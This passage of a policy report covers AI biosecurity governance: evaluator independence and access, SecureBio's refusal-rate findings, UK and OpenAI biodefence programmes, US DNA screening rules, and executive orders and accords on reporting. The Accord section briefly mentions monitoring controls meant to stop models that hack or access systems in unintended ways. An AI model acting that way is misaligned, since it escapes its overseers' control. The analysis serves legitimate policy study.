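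For the next model, OpenAI also supplied a version without trained refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that after the limited release in June, the model refused 66% of the high-risk BioTIER prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. It was unusually permissive, but also unusually helpful to legitimate biologists, answering 99% of the safe prompts. Publishing a result this unfavorable to OpenAI is better evidence of SecureBio's independence than a statement of principle, though it comes from one report on a company that has kept working with SecureBio.

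### Working for both sides

SecureBio licenses tests to several frontier developers and assesses their models before release, according to a review of 2025 by Mueller and Donoughe, who lead the organisation and its AI team (Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*). It also has a research contract with CAISI, a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and further grants from what the review calls the "Foundation Model Forum", presumably the Frontier Model Forum. If so, SecureBio also receives some developer money through the industry body.

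In February 2026 SecureBio added the European Union's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the EU's AI Act, to the bodies it works with. SecureBio is part of a group led by the non-profit FAR.AI that will monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for the office (SecureBio, 2026). Over three years SecureBio will supply existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones and compare models with human experts.

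Having many clients makes SecureBio less dependent on any one of them, and companies and governments that use the same tests can compare results. But a regulator may end up judging developers with tests that those developers have already licensed and run many times. Developers can benefit from this without cheating, because engineers who choose between versions of a model partly by their virology scores will gradually fit the model to the test. SecureBio's hidden questions reduce this problem, and the AI Office could reduce it further by commissioning hidden questions that are used only in official tests.

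The more serious conflict comes from SecureBio's work on the models themselves. It gave developers training data and lists of dangerous biological topics, which they used to filter what several frontier models learned. Mueller and Donoughe do not name these models. If SecureBio later tests one of them, it is partly evaluating its own work. A low score would suggest that the filtering worked, while a high one might embarrass both SecureBio and its client. SecureBio promises to disclose relevant conflicts in its reports, but a second evaluator should run at least some of the tests on any model SecureBio helped build.

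Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. They cite research finding that such incentives systematically biased financial auditors' findings in management's favour. This can happen even with an honest evaluator who gives a good client the benefit of the doubt too often. Koivula and Tlaie add that evaluators may own shares in AI companies or hope to work for one.

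Other evaluators besides SecureBio also have ties to the industry. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies but uses their products without paying for all the computing power, works in a building that also hosts some of their staff, and employs people who have close friends or relations at those companies. The consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will have employee-like access inside Anthropic, also has a business relationship with the company to promote its AI tools. METR disclosed its ties, but the press releases about Accenture's role did not address the firm's potential conflict of interest.

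Only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, and like CAISI, they struggle to find experts with no ties to developers. Banning all such ties would leave very few evaluators, so disclosing them and getting a second opinion is more practical.

### Who sets the terms of access

The need to be invited back may influence an evaluator more than money does. SecureBio agreed to five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release and received four. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio disclosed that it had to test less than it wanted. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that 10 to 14 days' notice before a release is common.

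An evaluator can refuse a developer's terms, but the developer can then release the model without that evaluator's assessment. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) accepts that outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise, but supports them only "where appropriate", which leaves the choice largely to developers. No American law currently requires developers to give outside evaluators access.

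Evaluators also rely on AI companies' employees being willing to talk to them. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on sensitive company information. Whoever is right, a contract that lists what staff may tell evaluators would protect the employees and the company's secrets.

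Public disclosure gives evaluators some leverage, because readers will find out if a company allows an evaluator four days when the standard is 20. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 also has separate sections on the biological evaluations by SecureBio and by CAISI (OpenAI), so if a developer bars an evaluator from one model, readers can see that the evaluator's section is missing. But bad publicity did not get SecureBio more than four days.

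### A public-private forum

In December 2024 the US AI Safety Institute was seeking advice on AI models trained for chemistry and biology. In its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security urged the institute to set up a public-private forum where government, industry and biosecurity experts could share information. The centre also suggested a secure digital platform where developers, agencies and trusted evaluators could exchange test results too hazardous to publish. The public would get partial information, and some experts outside government would see and critique the full details.

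The centre was concerned with biological design tools, where existing arrangements are weakest. Hundreds of these tools are available, many from universities and small companies that have little money for safety testing and may not know that their tool is dangerous. These developers are not represented in an industry body for the makers of frontier models. The centre proposed that government research grants include money reserved for outside evaluation, and that the institute publish guidance on choosing a trustworthy evaluator.

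Such a forum would suit warnings that concern everybody, such as a new way in which a chatbot helps people operate a design tool. It would not suit the details of an unrepaired jailbreak, because with hundreds of members, somebody is likely to leak them. Companies might also share less with officials present. The forum would therefore need smaller groups inside it, and such a group might look much like the Frontier Model Forum with a few officials added.

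### Assessors that developers do not pay

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research and development centres to assess AI models. Universities and non-profits run these centres, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, for government sponsors. Their sponsorship agreements restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They already have secure buildings and technical staff.

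The proposal concerns the classified cyber tests that the White House ordered in June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it. The Federation wants the centres to check this process, but cleared officials would still make the final decision. Developers in the scheme are asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model, far longer than SecureBio had with Astra.

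For biology, the idea would solve the funding problem and much of the secrecy problem. The centres that the Federation names specialise in computing and security, so the government would need to find others or hire biologists. The centres would also be more independent of companies than of officials, because the Defense Department would choose them. The NSA is part of that department, so a centre that disagreed with the agency would be contradicting its own sponsor. Companies and the government would both find it harder to influence a mixed panel of one government-funded centre and one outside evaluator.

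Paying for an outside assessor does little good if the developer decides who sees the result. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute authorised Scale AI as the first outside company to test models on its behalf, and developers could choose whether the institute saw their scores (FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*). The planned tests covered subjects such as mathematics and coding, where withholding a score would do little harm. In biology, a developer would have a strong reason to withhold a bad score, and officials would see mostly the favourable results.

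### A clearing house for warnings

The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes that Congress fund a clearing house for reports of dangerous AI capabilities, including the ability to help with biological weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, would collect reports from many sources and send each to the people who can act on it. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before news of a capability leaks or a developer announces it. The bureau would also share information about AI that helps defenders.

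This would fill a gap, since neither the Forum nor SecureBio has a duty to inform the officials responsible for vaccines or DNA screening. But the bureau administers export controls, the power that the Commerce Department used to suspend Fable 5. A developer would be reporting its most serious findings to the office best placed to take its product off the market. An evaluator could make the first report and withhold the model's name until officials had agreed how they would use it, though an emergency would leave no time for that.

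### The example of cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has had intermediaries since the late 1990s. Companies in one industry, such as banking, warn each other about attacks through an information sharing and analysis centre, which also passes warnings to and from the government. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that his organisation's channel complements these centres (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He advised officials to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, because building on trusted relationships is faster. He also asked for clearer rules on what companies may share and on when agencies might have to release it.

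His advice makes more sense for cyber threats, where the channels already reach the people who must respond. The Forum's channel reaches six AI companies, but a biological warning may also need to reach DNA manufacturers, public health agencies and vaccine developers. Connecting them will take new work, whichever organisation does it.

Legal protection and a working system are not enough to ensure that people use a channel for sharing information. The US government also runs an automated exchange for cyber threat data, which had both, but in 2024 the Homeland Security Department's inspector general found that participation and the amount of data shared had fallen steeply since 2020. That exchange is different from the industry centres, so its decline does not show that their members have stopped sharing.

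Sharing is harder for AI developers than for banks, because a developer that reports a jailbreak or a dangerous capability is describing a fault in its own product. A bank that reports an attack is usually describing what a criminal did, and the warning does it little harm if the centre removes its name. However, six companies whose safety researchers know each other may build trust more easily than thousands of banks, and each can notice if another receives information without sharing any. The Forum could build on this by telling its members, and ideally the public, which companies had contributed in the past year.

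## Joint work on defences against biological threats

A warning about a dangerous model is useful only if the people who receive it can strengthen defences against the threat. Governments and AI developers are trying to build some of those defences together, often using the same kinds of model that prompted the warnings. They want to detect outbreaks sooner, develop vaccines and treatments faster, and stop suppliers from sending dangerous DNA to customers who might misuse it. Many DNA suppliers have screened orders for years, but most of the joint work on outbreaks and vaccines is too new to have produced results.

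### How AI could help defenders

Health agencies detect outbreaks by looking for unusual patterns in reports from clinics and farms, and by genetically sequencing samples. A language model could combine reports that arrive in different formats and languages. A model trained on genetic sequences might recognise a pathogen that doesn't closely match anything in a database, which would matter most if the pathogen were engineered. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens offline, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Working offline would make the model useful in remote clinics, but so far these claims come only from the company.

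In vaccine development, an AI model can search the literature, suggest candidates and help plan experiments, but this speeds up only part of the work. If a model cuts the time needed to choose a candidate from 20 days to five, but trials and manufacturing take as long as before, patients get the vaccine at most 15 days sooner.

OpenAI's most concrete laboratory result is a reduction in the cost of making proteins, which is useful in medicine but is not biodefence. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to direct an automated laboratory, which tried over 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds. The cost of the ingredients for a standard protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) credits the saving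 of about 40% to the whole system, since the model had laboratory robots, access to the literature and people to prepare samples. Measuring the model's own contribution would require running the same laboratory with human experts or ordinary optimisation software in charge.

### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain announced the largest joint project, the AI Biosecurity Lab, on 24 October 2026. It will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) calls it the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation, backed by up to £300 million, a third of which is public money.

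| Contributor | Stated value | What it will provide |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million | Money |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing power, model credits and trusted access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, trusted access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | None given | Research collaboration, and possibly access to Gemini and its science models |
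| Basecamp Research | None given | Access to its biological AI models, and technical expertise |

A credit is a prepaid right to use a company's models. The Lab can't use it to pay a biologist, buy a sequencing machine or run a clinical trial. The company sets the price of its models, so providing £100 million in credits probably costs it less than £100 million. The computing power may be more flexible if the Lab can run other models on it, but the government has not said whether it can. The government also has not said how many years the contributions must last. If spread over five years, the public money would come to £20 million a year.

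The Lab is part of a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* puts the initiative's total at £165 million. This matches the Lab's £100 million plus the £65 million that Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and other medical products used against biological threats). The initiative brings the Lab together with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. This should give the Lab partners who understand human disease, animal disease and weapons, and who can use the tools that work. The Lab will also work with the medicines regulator to prepare for emergencies and inform the regulation of medicines designed with AI.

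The Lab's first tasks are to detect emerging threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. The Hindustan Times article adds a second aim, ensuring that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The Lab's broad mission does include preventing biological threats, but the government has not asked it to test models, which UK AISI already does, so for now it does not add another check on the companies supporting it.

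The plan fits Britain's 2023 Biological Security Strategy, under which the government aims to make the country resilient to biological threats by 2030 and to build a "Biothreats Radar" that combines information from across government (HS Today's *UK to Launch ‘Biothreats Radar’ While Addressing the Risks of Biotechnology*). The Lab's detection tools could send alarms to this central system. But the government did not name a director, opening date or first research project in its announcement, and Eastern Eye noted that details of the Lab's remit and operations had yet to emerge.

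### Who gets access to GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI's contribution to the Lab includes access through Rosalind Biodefense, a programme it launched on 29 May 2026. The programme is built around GPT-Rosalind, the company's restricted model for biological research, and offers two routes of access.

Teams building defensive tools can apply to OpenAI for free use of the model and help launching their product. Applications are open to universities, non-profits, companies and groups linked to governments anywhere in the world. Suitable projects include modelling epidemics, detecting outbreaks and developing countermeasures. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, applicants who already have a tool should explain how it would make society more resilient and what support they need.

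Under the other access route, selected US government bodies and allied partners with approved public health or biodefence missions request access, and OpenAI reviews the request. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the users as vetted and promises safety, security and accountability controls. It does not explain what the vetting consists of, how many people in an approved organisation may use the model, or what would make the company withdraw access, so outsiders can't judge how strict the checks are.

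OpenAI announced work with three well-known institutions:

- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is combining AI with supercomputers, simulation and laboratory tests to design and evaluate possible countermeasures. The head of its programme, Shankar Sundaram, said his team was examining how AI tools could help scientists interpret data and choose stronger candidates.
- Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory "intends to integrate" GPT-Rosalind into its protein-engineering platform. It wants to screen altered enzymes faster, for use in treatments and in studying new biological threats.
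- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, received access for its 100 Days Mission, an effort to have vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Buntz reports that this includes work on the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola, which was then spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda and had no licensed vaccine.

Livermore had begun its work and the Applied Physics Laboratory was still planning, but OpenAI reported no results from any of the three partnerships. A few days later, the company wrote in its biodefence plan that such partnerships "will help generate evidence" of how AI can strengthen resilience. That is a fair description of a pilot, but it also means that governments that sign up now are relying on what the technology might achieve, and they should agree beforehand how to measure success. CEPI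 could, for example, record how long each stage of vaccine development takes with and without the model.

The launch came about a week after President Trump postponed an order that would have created a government process for reviewing the most powerful models before release. Buntz observes that OpenAI was therefore setting its own terms for early government access. The company had briefed the White House and several agencies, but it still chose who would qualify.

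According to the same article, Trump's 2027 budget request would eliminate the federal Hospital Preparedness Program but spare countermeasure development and the national stockpile. If Congress agreed, the government could have better tools for designing treatments while hospitals became less ready to give them to patients.

### How the new American DNA rules work

A pathogen design, whether from a person or a model, is harmless until someone makes the pathogen. Companies that make synthetic DNA can therefore stop an attack that a model's safeguards missed. In 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common way to check sequences and customers, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. American officials followed with voluntary guidance in 2010.

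In April 2024 the government published a framework that made screening a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the path forward after his order as uncertain. Under the older rules, a stricter standard was due to take effect in October 2026. It would require suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they look unlike anything on a government list. Microsoft's researchers had shown that screening software could miss such sequences. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that eleven days before the deadline, officials had not issued the guidance they had promised on how to comply.

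The White House issued the replacement DNA screening policy on 5 November, 15 months late. It takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives the most detailed account. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* reports that OpenAI has given NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, a grant for an international system to flag biological threats from AI.

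Under the policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The supplier checks who the customer is and runs every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) through screening software that NIST has verified. The operator of the software reports flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports concerns it cannot resolve. Suppliers must keep their records for at least eight years.

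NIST writes the standards and maintains the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also send test orders to check whether software and suppliers detect these sequences. Under the older framework, suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*.

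The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that verified software has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

This divides the work sensibly, because government specialists know which sequences are dangerous, while suppliers see the orders and know the customers. Officials don't need to inspect millions of harmless purchases, and suppliers don't have to decide alone what counts as a threat. The government also has some power to enforce these rules, whereas NIST cannot make an AI developer act on CAISI's findings. A DNA supplier without certification will lose its federally funded customers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can also count against the whole institution.

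### What the rules leave out

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both covered and uncovered customers may decide to screen everyone, because running two systems is awkward. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut competitors that screen. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes the policy will encourage suppliers to screen all customers, and expects it to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers.

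The rules for benchtop synthesisers apply to new machines. Manufacturers are encouraged, but not required, to buy back or exchange the many already in use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who raised this problem, considers screening necessary but only one of many measures. She wants more money for vaccine research and hospital readiness, which would help whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate.

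NIST has to do much of the work quickly, and its duties depend on "the availability of funding". This is a serious weakness because design tools keep changing and screening software needs constant updates. A supplier could pass NIST's test this year and miss a new kind of sequence next year. If NIST cannot afford to repeat the tests, certification will gradually become a less reliable guide for customers to how well a supplier screens.

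The rules are also only national. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and proposes adding screening to the two governments' talks on AI. Britain has published its own guidance for suppliers and their customers (UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers who want American customers would have to follow them. Companies that sell only in their home market would not have this incentive to screen.

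NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier selling to American or foreign customers, building on bipartisan bills in both chambers. The Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year, and NIST would test screening software against sequences designed with AI. The next president could discard an executive policy more easily than a law.

Better enforcement also raises the question of what to publish. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, has set targets for 2030 that include having more than 80% of companies screen orders and 90% of providers return correct results in realistic tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, also want it to be hard for an attacker to tell which provider might let an order through. NIST will have to tell researchers which suppliers are certified, but it can share the details of a failed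 test only with the supplier until the supplier has fixed the fault. It could still publish the overall failure rate so that Congress can see whether the system is improving.

### Depending on American AI companies

A laboratory that builds its tools around one company's model may struggle to switch to another. Its staff learn how that model behaves, its software connects to that company's service, and its scientists may have to repeat their checks after every update. Free credits make this more likely, because the laboratory pays nothing for the first years and starts paying once it depends on the model.

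Britain also has reason to worry about relying on American models. When a US export order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers lost the model for more than two weeks. If the Lab had been using it to track an outbreak, British scientists would have had to stop or change models because of a dispute between an American company and its government. Britain lags behind the United States and China in building frontier models, as Reid (2026) notes in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, so it could have done little about the interruption.

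Having several suppliers protects the Lab against a price rise or a dispute with one of them, but less so against an American export order, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American and Google DeepMind has an American owner. For essential work such as outbreak detection, the Lab should therefore keep a tested backup on computers in Britain, perhaps an open-weight model, even if it is somewhat less capable. It should also spend its public money on things it will still own when the credits run out, including data and laboratory equipment.

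The Lab can still reasonably accept the credits, because frontier models are expensive to use and the government would otherwise have to buy the same access or do without it. The Lab only needs to avoid plans that would fail if the companies stopped giving credits.

### When the firms being tested also help pay

OpenAI and Anthropic are helping one British organisation while another, UK AISI, keeps finding major safety gaps in leading models (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). A minister who hopes to renew £200 million in company support might want the next such finding to get little attention.

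Keeping the two organisations apart reduces this risk. UK AISI received another £120 million of public money in the same package, so a company that withdrew its credits in anger would hurt the Lab but not UK AISI's budget. The separation is incomplete, though, because OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic also support UK AISI's Alignment Project, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). There are personal ties as well. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the Lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. Few people understand both government and frontier AI, so some movement between them is hard to avoid. The government should still publish these connections and the terms attached to any gift.

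The Lab could face a conflict of interest over medicines. It is meant to help inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines, and OpenAI sells GPT-Rosalind to drug companies. Advice that made approval easier could help patients and also increase a supplier's profits. The advisory committee could have people without ties to the suppliers review such advice.

Lab scientists may also discover during ordinary work that a supplier's model gives dangerous help. They will use these models on real biological problems every day and may notice things that a short test before release would miss. The agreements for credits and access should let them report such findings directly to UK AISI without asking the supplier first. Otherwise, the government could be funding an organisation that knows about a danger but is not free to tell the government's own testers.

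Companies can also win credit for supporting rules that mostly bind others. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory DNA screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). ChinaTalk points out that the cost falls mainly on DNA suppliers and hardly affects AI development. The proposal may still be right, and leaders of American DNA companies signed the letter too, although those that already screen would benefit if cheaper rivals had to do the same. AI companies that support screening still need safeguards on their own models.

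### Giving more people powerful models

Trusted access rests on the idea that defenders should have better tools than attackers. Denying everyone access to a model would not achieve that, because public health teams would go without it while an attacker could still use an open-weight model. But each approved organisation adds employees who might misuse the model and accounts that someone might steal. Rosalind Biodefense is open to applicants worldwide, which helps countries with poor defences but makes applicants harder to check.

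The risk varies widely by project. A team that models how an epidemic spreads mostly needs help with statistics and code. The enzyme work planned at the Applied Physics Laboratory requires more detailed biology and is partly intended to study new threats. OpenAI could approve capabilities for each project, so that the epidemic modellers never receive help with altering a pathogen. This would take more staff time than approving a whole organisation once, but would limit what a thief could do with a stolen account.

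Monitoring is harder when the user is a government. OpenAI can't notice misuse without seeing how people use the model, but a defence laboratory may not want a company to read its questions, because they could reveal which threats worry the laboratory most. The laboratory could keep the records of its use and have its own security staff review them. OpenAI would then have to trust the laboratory to report a problem, so the access agreement should specify what the laboratory must report and how quickly.

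OpenAI could make the programme easier to judge by publishing how many organisations it has approved, refused and suspended, and what the approved projects have achieved. If, after two years, hundreds of teams had access and none had produced a better test, vaccine or warning system, the extra risk would be hard to justify.

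## Voluntary agreements and legal duties

Developers in the United States mostly decide what to tell officials about their models' biological capabilities, and OpenAI decides who may join its biodefence programme. Some developers have promised to report dangerous findings, and a few laws now require reports. The main questions about any such promise or law are who must report, what they must report, to whom and how soon, and what happens if the result is bad.

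### What developers promise

The largest developers publish frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities, with thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's "High". They describe safeguards in detail but are vaguer about informing governments. In the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, the company aims to inform the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The information may include test results and the company's plans for reducing the risk. Google DeepMind decides whether the risk is unmitigated and which authorities are appropriate, and it sets no deadline for informing them.

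This promise does not require the company to report a danger that it believes its filters have dealt with. Officials might therefore never hear about a dangerous capability behind a good filter, although they would want to know about it if someone stole the model or bypassed the filter.

Anthropic made a firmer commitment in its 2025 policy, promising to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's ordinary standard. Claude Opus 4 met that condition in May 2025. But the policy did not name the body or specify what Anthropic would tell it, and Anthropic could change the policy at any time.

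Companies have reason to keep some discretion, since an early result can be wrong and different agencies need to know about different dangers. But a company could still name a contact in advance and promise to call within, say, three days of confirming a result.

Public promises have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against companies that deceive the public. In *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (2026), the lawyer Kaletka points out that the FTC, sector regulators and civil courts can all still hold AI companies to account. However, if a company says only that it "may" tell somebody, it can hardly break that promise by staying silent.

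### The reporting duty of 2023

The United States briefly had a reporting duty. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to make developers of very large models tell the Commerce Department about their training plans and how they protected a model's parameters from theft. Developers also had to share their red-teaming results, including whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

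The duty applied to general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The lower threshold was sensible because biological design tools need far less computing power than chatbots. Neither President Trump's 2026 order on frontier models nor California's law on them has a similar threshold for biology.

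In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the duty lasted less than 15 months. Critics had doubted whether a law about defence production could support permanent reporting on commercial software. Another weakness was that the order required a company to report an alarming score but not to delay the release.

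### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with three more developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order is mainly about cybersecurity. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for testing models.

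The order never mentions biology, and it classes a model as a "covered frontier model" based only on its "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was excellent at virology problems but mediocre at hacking would not be covered, and neither would a specialised design tool.

The best general models tend to be good at many things, so the government will probably receive most of the chatbots that matter for biology anyway. But agencies that receive a model for a cyber test may not test its biological capabilities. The three agencies in charge know about finance, electronic intelligence and computer security. The order requires them to consult the Commerce Department through NIST but does not name the health department. The government therefore still depends on CAISI's own agreements for biological testing.

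Developers may give the government access for "up to 30 days", so access could last only two days. The period ends when the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, and the public may get it later. If the partners had a model for two weeks before its public release, officials could start testing as much as six weeks before that release. Six weeks is still too short for a laboratory trial with novices. The administration had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq.

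The order provides for conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property, nondisclosure and use. A limit on use could ease developers' fear that officials will use a test result against them in an unrelated dispute. But the order leaves the terms to the framework and creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer without a separate contract might have no remedy if officials ignored the conditions.

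The order does not specify what should follow a bad result. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and the section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. But officials have other powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Fable 5. The Mondaq article suggests that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds. This pressure may persuade companies to take part, but it does not assure them of how officials will use the results.

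### The unpublished framework

The White House says it finished the framework on time, at the start of August. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it did not plan to publish the text and would give the details only to participating companies. CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished in September. In response to the Protect Democracy Project's lawsuit, the government said on 30 October that it would withhold all 60 pages it had found.

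The government had to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list, which includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. In another 28 records, nearly all emails, officials told AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The first dates from 25 June, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

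The government's reasons for withholding the records include national security and the confidentiality of the companies' customer lists. The government also relied on the 2015 cyber information-sharing law, which in this case helped it keep its own testing programme secret. Bot Mutiny reviewed documents in early November and found no court ruling in them on whether these reasons were valid.

Some secrecy may be justified. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* thinks the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which could be strategically valuable and worth keeping private. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees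 "no good reason to hide how the program works".

Chilson is right, and the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers separate public and private information in much the same way. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complains that the public will not learn which companies take part, who the trusted partners are or how officials judge a model. Semafor reports that more than two dozen organisations from left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework.

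Secrecy also favours large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the framework. A small company cannot easily prepare for a review whose rules it has not read. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. If the government ever extended the scheme to biology, vaccine developers and DNA suppliers could use such criteria to check whether they qualified.

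### The White House Accord

Biology does appear in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to set up:

- controls that monitor its models during training and use, in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
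- an internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of its board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs

The monitoring has a narrower purpose than this list suggests. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), it is meant to ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. A White House statement in December, quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), used similar words about biosecurity. This wording describes a model misbehaving on its own, but the usual biological worry is that a model will do what a dangerous user asks. A company could arguably keep its promise without testing whether its model helps novices cause biological harm.

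Government and company representatives met on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They had not yet decided which "critical areas" the controls must cover, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

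Under the Accord, auditors report problems to the company's board. The law firms' summaries mention no duty to tell the government or to delay a release. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement. It could still matter in court. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that did not sign.

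### What European and state laws require

The European Union, California and New York have turned some of these promises into duties.

| Law | Who must report | What, and to whom | When | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Risk assessments and serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Assessment normally by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission can demand changes, restrict or recall a model, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
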